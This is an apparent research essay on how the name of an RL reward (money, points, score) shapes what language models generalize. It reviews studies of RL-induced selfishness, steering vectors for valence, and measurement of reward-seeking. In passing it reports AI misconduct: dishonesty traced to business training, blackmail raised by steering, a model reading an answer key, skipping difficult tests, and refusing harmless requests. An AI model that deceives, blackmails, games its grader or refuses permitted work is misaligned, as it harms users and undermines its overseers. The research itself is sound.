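### Chips, marks, credit and profit

What poker chips mean depends on the surrounding text. In a cash game, a player can exchange the chips for money at any time. In a tournament, they have no cash value and only determine who stays in. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same hands of poker, with one sentence in the prompt specifying the kind of game. The cash-game copy should become more acquisitive, and the tournament copy more competitive.

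An exam total is a score, because each mark records an examiner's opinion of an answer, though examiners award marks one at a time and add them up like points. RL on exam questions with marks shown in the prompt should make a model attend to what examiners look for. If the prompt also shows a class ranking, the model might also become somewhat competitive.

A credit score is a score in the ordinary sense, because it is a credit agency's judgment of how likely someone is to repay a loan. People want a high one mainly to get loans, so it is a means to other ends, like money. But they can't spend it or give it away, and borrowing and repaying may raise it more than a large bank balance would. Training a model with RL to raise credit scores should therefore make it try to look reliable to lenders, but need not make it try hard to accumulate cash.

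A company's profit is the hardest to classify. It is money, but it belongs to the owners, and the manager who increases it may receive none of it. Investors use it to judge the manager, and newspapers use it to rank companies. A trading game that displays profit could strengthen any of the three habits, so an experiment that used only profit could not show which concept was responsible.

Researchers could check how a model interprets such a prompt before they train it. They could build concept vectors for money, points and score, using texts about the other two concepts as the comparison for each, and then measure whether the word "tournament" shifts the model's activations from money towards points.

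### The Prisoner's Dilemma study

The experiment closest to the claim used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The iterated game repeats this for many rounds.

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, used RL to maximize a language model's payoff against a cooperative opponent, and the model took to defecting. They then compared it with the model from before RL on three tests from outside the game:

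- In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say.
- Social Value Orientation is a task about allocating resources. As *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) explains, it measures how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare relative to their own.
- The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire asks how far people agree with statements about their own greatness and about their rivals.

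The trained model behaved consistently more selfishly and individualistically. The study's abstract doesn't include the model's name, the number of prompts or training runs compared, or the size of any effect, so its description would fit a model that kept two dollars more out of a hundred or one that kept forty more.

Even so, the result favours the idea that narrow RL can affect behaviour well beyond its task, since a questionnaire about narcissism has little in common with a payoff table. It is harder to tell which concept produced the effect, because the abstract doesn't say whether the prompts described payoffs as dollars, points or years in prison. The word "individualistic" gives a hint, because in research on Social Value Orientation an individualist wants the largest amount for themselves, while a competitor wants the largest lead. If Jiao and colleagues use the word in that sense,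 their model resembles the acquisitive player who takes 55 and leaves 30.

### Payoffs, selfishness or defection?

The behavior this training rewarded depended heavily on the partner. Over ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates, constant defection earns 50 and constant cooperation earns 30. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while constant cooperation still earns 30. Of these two strategies, a model trying to raise its payoff would therefore choose defection with the first partner and cooperation with the second. In the study, the model's highest rewards presumably came from exploiting a partner who never retaliated.

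The model could therefore have learned to raise its own payoff, to put itself first, or to choose the uncooperative option. These would produce the same behavior during training but different behavior in other situations.

| Test | If it learned to raise its payoff | If it learned to put itself first | If it learned to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $100 with a stranger | Keeps more | Keeps more | Unclear |
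| Choose who gets the only comfortable bed on a shared trip | No change | Takes the bed | No change |
| Keep or break a promise when breaking it gains nothing | No change | No change | Breaks it |

The questionnaire result is some evidence against the payoff explanation, because narcissism items involve no payoffs. Ordinary fine-tuning provides some too, because it can make a model more selfish in general without training on payoffs. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 36 personality-test items was enough to shift a model's behaviour broadly towards an antisocial profile. But they didn't use RL, and they trained on descriptions of the personality itself, which teaches selfishness much more directly than a payoff table does.

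The most useful control would train a second copy against tit for tat. This copy would also be rewarded for its own payoff, but it would maximize that payoff by cooperating. If it later kept more in the Dictator Game too, the cause would be a concern with payoffs. If only the copy that had exploited its partner kept more, selfishness or defection would explain the result better. A third copy could be rewarded for the two players' combined payoff, so that it would still see the payoff table but gain nothing by taking from its partner.

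Some evidence suggests that a payoff table doesn't by itself determine what a model learns from it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent RL made language models greedy in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A different training method produced cooperation. In these games, the models' behavior evidently depended on how the payoffs entered the training updates, as well as on the payoffs shown in the text.

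Another problem with the Dictator Game is that it is usually worded in terms of money. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to divide $100 and to output only the number of dollars that the other player gets. A trained model might write a smaller number because it cares more about money, cares less about other people, or has been trained into favouring small numbers. Replacing the $100 with 100 hours of unpleasant chores would help to separate these explanations. A selfish model should then write a large number, giving most of the chores to the other player, while a model that favours small numbers would still write a small one.

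The same study also has two prompts that both include the $100 and differ only in whether they call the model "generous" or "selfish". A selfishness vector built from this pair would contain little of the money concept, and using it in Jiao and colleagues' before-and-after comparison could show whether RL had moved the model towards selfishness.

### Treating a means as an end

Acquisitiveness matters because people want money for what it buys. The charity in the example wants it for beds. A grader that rewards profit rewards getting money rather than using it, and a model that carries this over to a charity may keep raising funds when it should be opening shelters.

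*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) showed how little misplaced credit this takes. Its example has three states, which we can imagine as three kinds of week at the charity. An ordinary week has a reward of 0. Each week that the charity tries to start a fundraising drive, it has a 1% chance of succeeding. A week of fundraising has a reward of −1, because it takes staff away from the beds. The charity can then keep fundraising or spend the money on opening a new shelter, which has a reward of 20, and then it returns to ordinary weeks.

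With these numbers, the best policy opens a shelter whenever it can. In the long run the three kinds of week occur in the ratio 1 : 0.01 : 0.01, so the average reward is

(0.01 × 20 − 0.01 × 1) / 1.02 ≈ 0.19 per week.

A charity that only ever raises funds gets −1 per week, the worst average possible.

Suppose the grader wrongly gives a fundraising week +1 instead of −1 because fundraising leads to good things. Under this grading, opening shelters earns an average of 0.21 per week and endless fundraising earns 1, so a policy that maximizes reward never opens a shelter. Endless fundraising becomes the better policy once the reward for a fundraising week exceeds about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for opening a shelter.

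Marklund and colleagues proved a general version of this for their example. They describe a faulty reward as a mixture:

(1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is the true reward of a state, and V is its value, the reward an agent in that state can expect later, relative to the average. β measures how far the grader confuses the two. For any fixed β above zero, a policy that maximizes the mixture gets the worst possible average reward if the final goal is valuable enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is low enough.

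The confusion arises easily when the reward is learned from people's choices. People comparing two steps tend to prefer the one that leads somewhere better, but common methods of learning a reward assume that they judge each step only on how good it is in itself. Marklund and colleagues showed that when people compare single steps from the same starting point by where they lead, the learned reward equals V up to a constant, so the reward for a means includes all the value of its consequences.

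They identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: the final goal gives a large reward but is rarely reached, and a useful step towards it gives a small reward but is easy to repeat. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. Its learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

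Raising money often has the second property, since one can nearly always raise a little more. The theorem doesn't establish whether a language model would come to value money for its own sake. It describes a policy that perfectly maximizes a faulty reward, and RL on a trading game might only make the model better at trading. But the theorem does show why the size of the carry-over is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A model that learned to value money even slightly for its own sake, and then ran a charity for years, could do badly by the charity's own standards.

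Points and scores go wrong in other ways. Points have no use outside their game, so a model that pursued them elsewhere would be playing a game nobody had set. A score is supposed to measure something, and it becomes harmful when a model raises the measurement without improving the performance. (A model that seeks its own grader's approval is a special case.)

### Business training at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the training of the previous model, Opus 4.7, focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

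The card connects this with results from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, manages stock and sets prices, and its result is its final bank balance. The card gives balances at two settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model | High effort | Max effort |
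|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct earlier models had shown in the simulation. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 earned less because it was easier to scam and made worse deals. Anthropic is now working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

Losing the business training may not explain the whole fall in earnings. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs suggests that limited memory hurt the model's performance. At max effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its history more than twice as often. Consistent with this, Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7 at max effort but only 27% less at high effort, where memory was less of a problem.

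The card is at best suggestive evidence about the role of concepts. It doesn't identify money or profit as the cause of the dishonesty, or separate the effect of the business training from that of the training against adversarial agents, which might itself teach a model to deceive. It also doesn't specify how much of the "training" was RL, and the two models may differ in other ways. Finally, a simulated vending business closely resembles business training, so misconduct there is weaker evidence of distant generalization than misconduct at a charity would be.

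### Rewards that a model only reads

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that displayed rewards hardly matter. The researchers had a model attempt programming problems and tasks in a text-based science laboratory, adding each attempt and its reward to the prompt for the next one. In some runs they showed the correct reward. In others they flipped it so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, replaced it with a random value, or left it out.

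The model did better when it could see earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time. The reward values made little difference. The model did about as well with random or missing rewards as with true ones. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones, but still much better than with no memory of earlier attempts.

Kwon and colleagues then showed six models the same five attempts at each problem and changed only the rewards beside them. Seeing the attempts with their true rewards improved performance in 147 of 360 model-problem combinations. True rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those 147. This count probably understates the influence of reward, because a tie counted as no influence, but direct measurements of copying also show a small effect. Showing one model its earlier programs raised the share of new programs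 that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Adding true rewards raised the rate of copying the best program from 1.8% to 3.0% and lowered the rate of copying the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%.

None of this involved training, and the reward was only text that the model could use or ignore. In RL, flipping the rewards would reverse the updates and make the worst attempts more likely, even if the model never saw a reward. The finding is about learning within a single prompt and can't be used to predict what happens when rewards change the weights.

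We also can't learn much about names from this result, because Kwon and colleagues changed the number beside the word "Reward" but not the word itself. A word can strongly activate a concept, and so affect what RL would teach, even when the number next to it has no effect on the model.

Other studies changed the stakes of a game without training the model on it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that each point was worth either $50 or $5,000. This changed almost nothing in six versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 95% of the time at both rates, and it returned the other player's cooperation 96% of the time at $50 and 97% at $5,000. In one trust game, however, it repaid trust 66% of the time at $50 a point and 92% at $5,000. A simple link between money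 and greed would suggest that it would repay trust less often at the higher rate.

Stakes can also affect models in different directions. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), the payoffs were penalties, so a lower total was better. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. With penalties at a tenth of their usual size and the prompt in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread the numbers and tried to maximize its penalties. These models would therefore try different actions at the start of RL.

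### The missing test

None of these studies trains a model on a fixed task and changes only the name of the reward, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Researchers could extend the comparison of dollars with acorns to four versions of the trading game, which display the player's success as money, points, a score or "plims", a meaningless word. They could train a copy of the same model on each version, then test all four copies on new decisions under all four names. In one decision, the charity might choose between running the campaign, which adds 300 to its money, points, score or plims, and keeping the night shelter open, which adds nothing.

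This gives sixteen results. Each is how many percentage points more often the trained model chooses the larger displayed quantity than the untrained model does under the same test name. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Trained on | Tested on money | Tested on points | Tested on score | Tested on plims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 24 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Points | 9 | 20 | 14 | 9 |
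| Score | 8 | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| Plims | 8 | 9 | 8 | 14 |

Every result is at least 8, which would point to a general tendency to raise whatever number is displayed. The model trained on plims does about 6 points better on plims than on the other names. Plims meant nothing before training, so that advantage probably comes from the repeated word. The model trained on money has a 15-point advantage on money, and the roughly 9 points that the repeated word doesn't explain would be evidence that the concept of money also has an effect. The raised figures of 13 and 14 would suggest that the model represents points and score as related to money.

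Real results might look different. If all sixteen results were about equal, the name wouldn't matter. If only the four on the diagonal rose, and by the same amount, the model would have attached its habit to a word, and pretraining would have contributed little. If the whole money row were high, training on money might have strengthened something broad, or the model might just have learned the money game better.

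The last possibility needs care because a strange word may be harder to learn from, as unfamiliar rewards are for people. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins had students learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. Correct answers brought either a familiar "+1" or an abstract image that the instructions had just named as the goal. The students were right 79% of the time with points, 76% with one goal image throughout, and 65% with goal images that changed on every trial. The researchers should therefore explain "plims" once, keep the word constant, and train every copy to the same level of skill at the game.

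They would also need several training runs for each name, perhaps five for each of the four names, since two runs with the same name can differ by chance. As with acorns, they should measure the money direction during the plims game, in case the model treats plims as a currency.

Testing the model with related words would be another check on the 9 points. If training on dollars taught the model something about money, it should also favour the larger sum when the test mentions euros, wages or rent, whereas a preference that depended on the word "dollars" would weaken.

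The sixteen results measure only how often a model chooses more. To test whether the names also give the models different characters, the researchers could add the choice between a larger amount and a larger lead, and ask the question with and without an examiner. If the money model took the larger amount (55), the points model took the larger lead (40), and only the score model changed its answer for the examiner, then each concept would have had a different effect on what the models learned from RL.

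## A general direction for things going well or badly

A model trained to earn dollars in a trading game could recommend the fundraising campaign without having learned anything specific to money. In the game, a profit meant that the task was going well, and the model may represent 300 extra dollars for the charity as another task going well. If RL acts mainly on a general representation of success and failure, training on a game about acorns would lead to the same advice.

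Psychologists use the word valence for how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels. Here, it means only how good or bad a language model represents something as being. Sofroniew and colleagues found such a representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction along which their 171 emotion vectors differed most had joy and contentment towards one end and fear and sadness towards the other. Williams reports that an emotion's position along this direction correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of its pleasantness. The model's activations also shifted along this direction when the researchers changed the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller from a safe amount to a dangerous one.

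More specific concepts can still matter for behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised Claude's rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 72%. Yet adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered it, so the effect of desperation can't come only from its being unpleasant. The concept of money might likewise have effects that the concept of general success doesn't, and experiments are needed to find out which of the two concepts RL changes.

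### A maze of rulers and receipts

The best evidence for a general representation is the maze study, which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) describe at greater length in *How's it going?* To see what reward does to a model when nothing in the text sounds good or bad, they used three emoji with no obvious emotional associations. The rewarded symbol was a triangular ruler, the punished one was a card index, and the one with a tiny penalty was a receipt. The researchers called them Gold, Mold and Path, but the model never saw those names.

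The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters. Once RL had taught it to find its way through the maze, the researchers recorded its activations as it wrote the move that ended a run. They averaged these over runs that ended on each kind of tile, giving a(Gold), a(Mold) and a(Path), and computed two vectors:

v(Gold) = a(Gold) − ½·[a(Mold) + a(Path)]

v(Mold) = a(Mold) − ½·[a(Gold) + a(Path)]

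They also extracted control vectors in the same way from the model as it was before the maze training.

The trained model's two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected if they are the two ends of one scale. Part of this opposition comes from the formulas, because each average is added in one vector and subtracted in the other. Even if the three averages were unrelated, and so equally far from one another, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite.

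A stricter check subtracts only the average for the receipt runs, comparing a(Gold) − a(Path) with a(Mold) − a(Path). Three unrelated averages would give a cosine of +0.5, so any opposition must come from the model. The vectors were still nearly opposite. The receipt runs therefore lie roughly between the other two, as a neutral outcome should, although the three averages form a flattened triangle instead of a straight line.

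The vectors also had meaning outside the maze. When the researchers passed v(Mold) through the part of the network that turns activations into word probabilities, words about failure and impossibility got higher probabilities. v(Gold) fell on the pleasant side of the emotion vectors' valence direction and v(Mold) on the unpleasant side, while the control vectors showed no such pattern.

The maze axis aligned only weakly with valence, however, with a cosine of 0.12. This is probably not chance, since two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional activation space of a model this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the valence direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the axis's squared length (0.12² ≈ 0.014), so the axis mostly represents something other than pleasantness as the emotion stories defined it.

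### Four steering tests

Han and colleagues tested what the axis does by adding the vectors to the model's activations during tasks unrelated to solving the maze. Williams describes how they scored each test.

| Test | How the researchers measured it | Adding v(Gold) | Adding v(Mold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Another model rated the tone of answers about the model's state and the maze emoji | More positive | More negative |
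| Backtracking | Looked for loops of self-correction in school maths problems | Less | More |
| Confidence | Asked whether the model's own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" | Higher | Lower |
| Refusal | Counted how often the model declined requests | Lower | Higher |

Adding v(Mold) made the model backtrack severely. It interrupted correct work to announce a mistake, retracted the announcement, and then doubted itself again. It also refused harmless requests more often. Subtracting a vector had the opposite effect to adding it.

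A vector that represented only rulers or compass directions should not have all of these effects. A vector for agreeable language might explain many of them, since "True", compliance and a cheerful tone are all associated with saying yes. The backtracking is harder to explain with such a vector, because the model was working through a sum and nobody had asked it to agree to anything.

The researchers also measured the model's activations along the axis without steering. The activations lay further towards Gold when the model answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, and further towards Mold when it answered wrongly. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis can't be only a measure of confidence. On the school maths problems, however, the researchers took their reading immediately after a message told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong",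 so the reading may show only that the model had understood the message.

Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis, where functional welfare means the model's estimate of how well or badly it is doing relative to its goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything. Williams points out that this estimate differs from valence even in people. A calm chess player can know that a game is going badly without minding much, and someone close to a goal may feel mostly anxiety.

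The four tests also combine registering failure with reacting to it. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* points out that the axis does both, producing reactions such as refusing harmless requests. A model could do one without the other. If RL in the trading game changed how a model represents losses, the model might become better at noticing a bad trade, or more likely to give up after one.

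### Swapped emoji and untrained models

Most of the argument depends on two controls. In one, the researchers swapped the roles of the emoji, so that the symbol that had brought a penalty now brought the reward. The vectors' effects followed the reward, whereas they should have kept following the ruler if the original results had come from a faintly pleasant association with rulers.

Swapping the emoji is close to comparing dollars with acorns, because only the symbol attached to the reward changed. The general effects did not depend on which symbol it was, which shows that reward can affect a general representation without an emotionally loaded word. But the researchers chose these emoji because pretraining gave them so little emotional meaning, so the swap can't show what a loaded word would add.

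For the other control, the researchers added the vectors from the trained model to a copy that had never seen the maze. The same four effects appeared, as they did in models that had only been pretrained. The axis must therefore have been connected with failure, doubt and refusal before the maze training began. In the copy without maze training, however, the axis did not distinguish runs ending on rulers from runs ending on card indexes. The maze training connected those two outcomes to an existing axis, which is what Han and colleagues mean when they write that RL "recruits" it.

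The results also held for other model families, model sizes and RL algorithms, whether training changed all the parameters or only a small added set. They largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced RL, so reward itself may not be essential. Any training that makes a model reliably aim for one outcome may lead it to represent that outcome as success.

These results don't establish that the axis helped the model learn. Williams notes that the model doesn't need to represent reward to learn from it. It may first have learned to move towards rulers and only later come to represent reaching them as success, as a by-product. The steering tests also can't show that maze training made the model more cheerful or compliant elsewhere, because the researchers supplied the vector themselves.

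### When valence begins to influence choices

A model can represent valence long before it uses valence to make choices. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested this with two zones that had meaningless names such as "Zone K7". The model first wrote short passages about being in each zone, without steering. The researchers then fed the passages back to it and added a valence vector only while it processed those about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

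The words were identical in every condition, so only the stored activations could affect the choice. In five of seven open models, the choice shifted clearly towards a zone paired with positive steering and away from one paired with negative steering. Stronger steering generally had a larger effect.

The researchers repeated the test on four versions of OLMo-2-32B, saved at successive stages of its training. The valence direction was almost the same in all four, but it had almost no influence on the model's choices after pretraining. That influence grew somewhat with supervised fine-tuning and most during direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. The last stage, RL on problems with checkable answers, reduced the influence very slightly. In this model, pretraining supplied the representation, and mostly preference training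 connected it to choices.

In a variation more relevant to money, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering during Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. It also shifted the model's prediction of where a third person, who had visited neither zone, would want to go. The valence had apparently become a property of the place. RL on a trading game might similarly attach a general sense of good to money in particular, which would then affect later choices.

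### Did the model come to like rulers?

If the strong form of the claim is right, a model rewarded for reaching rulers should also favour rulers outside the maze. Andy Han, the study's first author, wrote some of the sentiment questions with this possibility in mind. When a reader asked about it, Han replied that the results were unclear and that the paper omits the analysis. Han's impression was that the model did not favour the rewarded emoji in other settings, but the researchers had not studied this rigorously.

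This is mild evidence against the strong form. The model had learned to pursue the ruler, and training had connected reaching it with success, yet the model showed no clear liking for rulers elsewhere. The value may have stayed attached to reaching a ruler in that maze.

An informal null result is weak evidence, however. The questions were about the model's opinion of the emoji, and a model's answers about itself can differ from its choices. A better test would be to have the model choose between two equally suitable emoji for a poster, many times, before and after training. Rewarding a model for getting money could also generalize differently from rewarding it for getting rulers. Pretraining data contains a great many descriptions of people pursuing money in many kinds of situations and very few of people pursuing rulers, so a reward for getting rulers has little existing behaviour to strengthen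 outside the maze.

### A value axis learned from points

Researchers can find a similar direction without training the model. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and sees +1 or −1 points after each attempt. They gave these conversations to Qwen3-8B and took its activations on the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule. The direction is the average activation on the words after the rule was satisfied in that paragraph, minus the average on the words before.

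In paragraphs about 25 held-out rules, the resulting direction gave a randomly chosen "after" word a higher reading than a randomly chosen "before" word more than 95% of the time. The "after" words always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that represented only position could also score well, which makes this test less convincing than the results on other tasks.

On 455 competition mathematics questions, the reading on the value axis was higher when the model answered yes to "Do you think your answer is correct?" than when it answered no. When the researchers asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the relation reversed. Steering the model towards high value made it say yes more often to the original question and less often to the inverted one, so the value axis can't simply be a direction for saying yes. Steering towards high value also reduced backtracking and made the model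 write shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value produced rambling comments and more changes of direction.

These effects resemble those of the maze axis, although one comes from reading points without training and the other from training on rewards that the model never saw. The resemblance doesn't establish that both methods found the same direction, which would mean that displayed scores and actual rewards share a representation in the model. The studies used different main models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, whose activations can't be compared directly. Testing whether the directions match would require constructing both vectors in one model and measuring the angle between them.

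Jiang and colleagues also used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a different preferred word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The preferred word had the highest value reading of the options in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would give, and in 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the reading on the preferred word also rose, by about 25 times as much as the reading on words the training hadn't favoured.

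Training on choices from a list also changed how the models wrote code, through a word that appeared in both tasks. When asked to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote fewer comments and fewer lines of code. Other words had no such effect. In models trained to avoid a word, using that word made the programs longer.

This supports the weak form of the claim, with DPO in place of RL. However, confidence carried over rather than a desire for grapefruit. When the researchers used steering to raise the value of an option in the user's list, the model did not choose it more often. They interpret the axis as the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than the attractiveness of a thing. By analogy, a model trained to earn dollars might become more confident in any plan that mentions dollars, and check it less carefully, without wanting money more.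 If a charity asked such a model for advice on a bequest, the problem would be overconfident advice rather than greed.

Training can also change the value reading in only one area. Supervised fine-tuning on school maths problems or on science questions raised the reading for new questions of the same kind, but not for harder maths problems from a set not used in training. A general direction doesn't imply that training has a general effect, because training may change only which situations move the activations along that direction.

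### One vector, four tasks

All of these studies treat a vector's direction as its meaning and its length as the strength of that meaning. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly in ordinary language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four unrelated tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Which task the model performs depends only on how strongly the vector is added.

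In another experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. So a researcher who adds a money vector to a valence vector cannot assume that the sum means "money is good".

Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange properties, whereas the maze and value axes are averages of activations that occurred naturally. One could object that this makes the axes more natural, but Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and asks anyone who considers them more natural to define what that means. The experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may work in the simple way.

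There is some evidence that different strengths of the maze vector act along a single axis. Adding and subtracting v(Gold) had opposite effects in all four tests, which would be surprising if the effects at different strengths were unrelated. Berg and Kaiser provide stronger evidence, because they tested a series of strengths on both sides of zero and found that choices mostly changed in step with the strength. A result at a single strength would be weaker evidence, whatever the vector was called.

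### Talking about risk and taking risks

A steering vector may also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to build steering vectors for risk-taking and tested them on four open models. They measured self-report with two questionnaires and behaviour with two risk-taking tasks. They counted an effect only if it was larger than those from steering with random directions.

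The result depended on what the researchers built the vector from. Vectors based on descriptions of personality changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed behaviour in none of 40. Vectors based on the model's own decisions changed behaviour in all 16 tests, typically by 42 times the standard deviation of the random directions' effects, but left questionnaire answers within the range that random directions produced. The two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles to each other.

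Vectors built from instructions about the task seemed to affect both how much risk the model took and how much it reported taking. But when the researchers removed twelve directions associated with wording, mostly words for quantities, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%. The researchers also combined a vector for behaviour with one for self-report, reversing the sign of one. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations made it report taking more risk while acting more cautiously, or the reverse.

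These results suggest two ways that a money vector could mislead. If researchers built it from stories about greedy people, it might make a model describe itself as greedy without changing its advice to the charity. If they built it from sentences containing dollar amounts, much of its effect might come from words for quantities. The first problem applies less to the maze axis, which changed refusals and backtracking as well as the model's descriptions of itself.

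### What a money vector would have to show

To show that RL on the trading game changes the model's advice to the charity through a money direction, researchers would need at least two money vectors, one built from texts about money and one from the model's choices when money conflicts with something else. The comparison texts should contain the same numbers but refer to acorns or kilometres, so that quantity cancels out.

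Each vector would then need controls of equal length. Berg and Kaiser compared valence with 24 random directions, and with directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. The concept directions matter because a random direction may not represent any concept, so any meaningful vector might look special beside it. For money, the most important comparisons would be with large versus small and with valence. If the large-versus-small vector also made the model recommend the campaign, the concept of money would not be needed to explain the recommendation.

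The researchers should test perhaps three steering strengths in each direction and look for a steady change in actual choices. They should also report how the effect varies between cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) notes that steering can work on average while its effect differs from one input to another. An average shift of ten percentage points could come from a small change in the advice to every charity or a large change in the advice to the few whose questions look like balance sheets.

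Successful steering would not prove that the model ordinarily uses the direction. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a "pain" direction that raised harmful choices from at most 4% to between 25% and 75% when researchers added it. Text that naturally moved the model's activations along the same direction never led it to choose the harmful option. However, states that arise without steering can also affect behavior. In their own experiments on Gemma 3 27B, rejecting the model's answers made it express more frustration and read an answer key 38 percentage points more often.

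Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model needs it. Williams discusses an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction for preferences between tasks. Adding it to Gemma-3-27B could make the model choose a task it would otherwise reject. Removing it barely changed the model's normal choices, so the direction was at most part of how the model decided. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, even adding it had no effect.

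For a claim about generalization, the removal has to happen during training. At every step of the trading game, the researchers would replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (h·u)·u

where u is the money vector scaled to length 1. This deletes the part of h that lies along the money direction and leaves the rest. After training, they would stop the deletion and ask the charity's question as usual.

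This should work because one of the two factors in the overlap formula is the inner product of the activations in the two situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other factor stays the same and that the activations along directions for money, success and everything else are (3, 2, 1) during the trade and (2, 1, 1) for the bequest. The inner product is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. Deleting the money direction during training reduces it to 3, while deleting the success direction reduces it to 7. In this example, money accounts for two thirds of the effect and general success for two ninths.

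A real experiment would train four copies on the same game and measure how far each one's advice shifts towards the campaign.

| Direction removed during training | If the concept of money carries the effect | If general success carries it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Advice shifts | Advice shifts |
| Money | Little or no shift | Advice still shifts |
| Success and failure | Advice still shifts | Little or no shift |
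| Random | Advice still shifts | Advice still shifts |

As in the comparison of reward names, all four copies would have to learn the game equally well. The researchers should also check that a simple classifier can no longer detect money in the altered activations. Money is a familiar concept, so it may occupy many directions, and a model that lost one of them could learn the game through the others. The researchers then couldn't tell from an unchanged shift in advice whether the concept mattered.

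## When a model learns to pursue its grader's approval

A trained model might also recommend the fundraising campaign because it expects the grader to prefer it. Such a model need not care about money, and it would switch to the night shelter if it came to believe that graders preferred shelters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is an extreme case of the attention to evaluation that the word "score" suggests.

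Suppose the trading game displays both dollars and points, the user asks for careful trades, and the model comes to believe that the grader checks only whether each answer is under a hundred words. A model that wants money keeps trading for profit, one that wants points raises the points counter, and one that wants to do the task well keeps trading carefully. A reward-seeker writes answers under a hundred words. In most training environments all four would behave alike, because profit, points, care and reward rise together.

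Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped, which it could do from habit without representing a grader. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may behave impeccably for as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. They also distinguish reward-seeking from metagaming, which means reasoning about oversight from outside the task's scenario. A model can reason at length about its grader without trying to win its approval.

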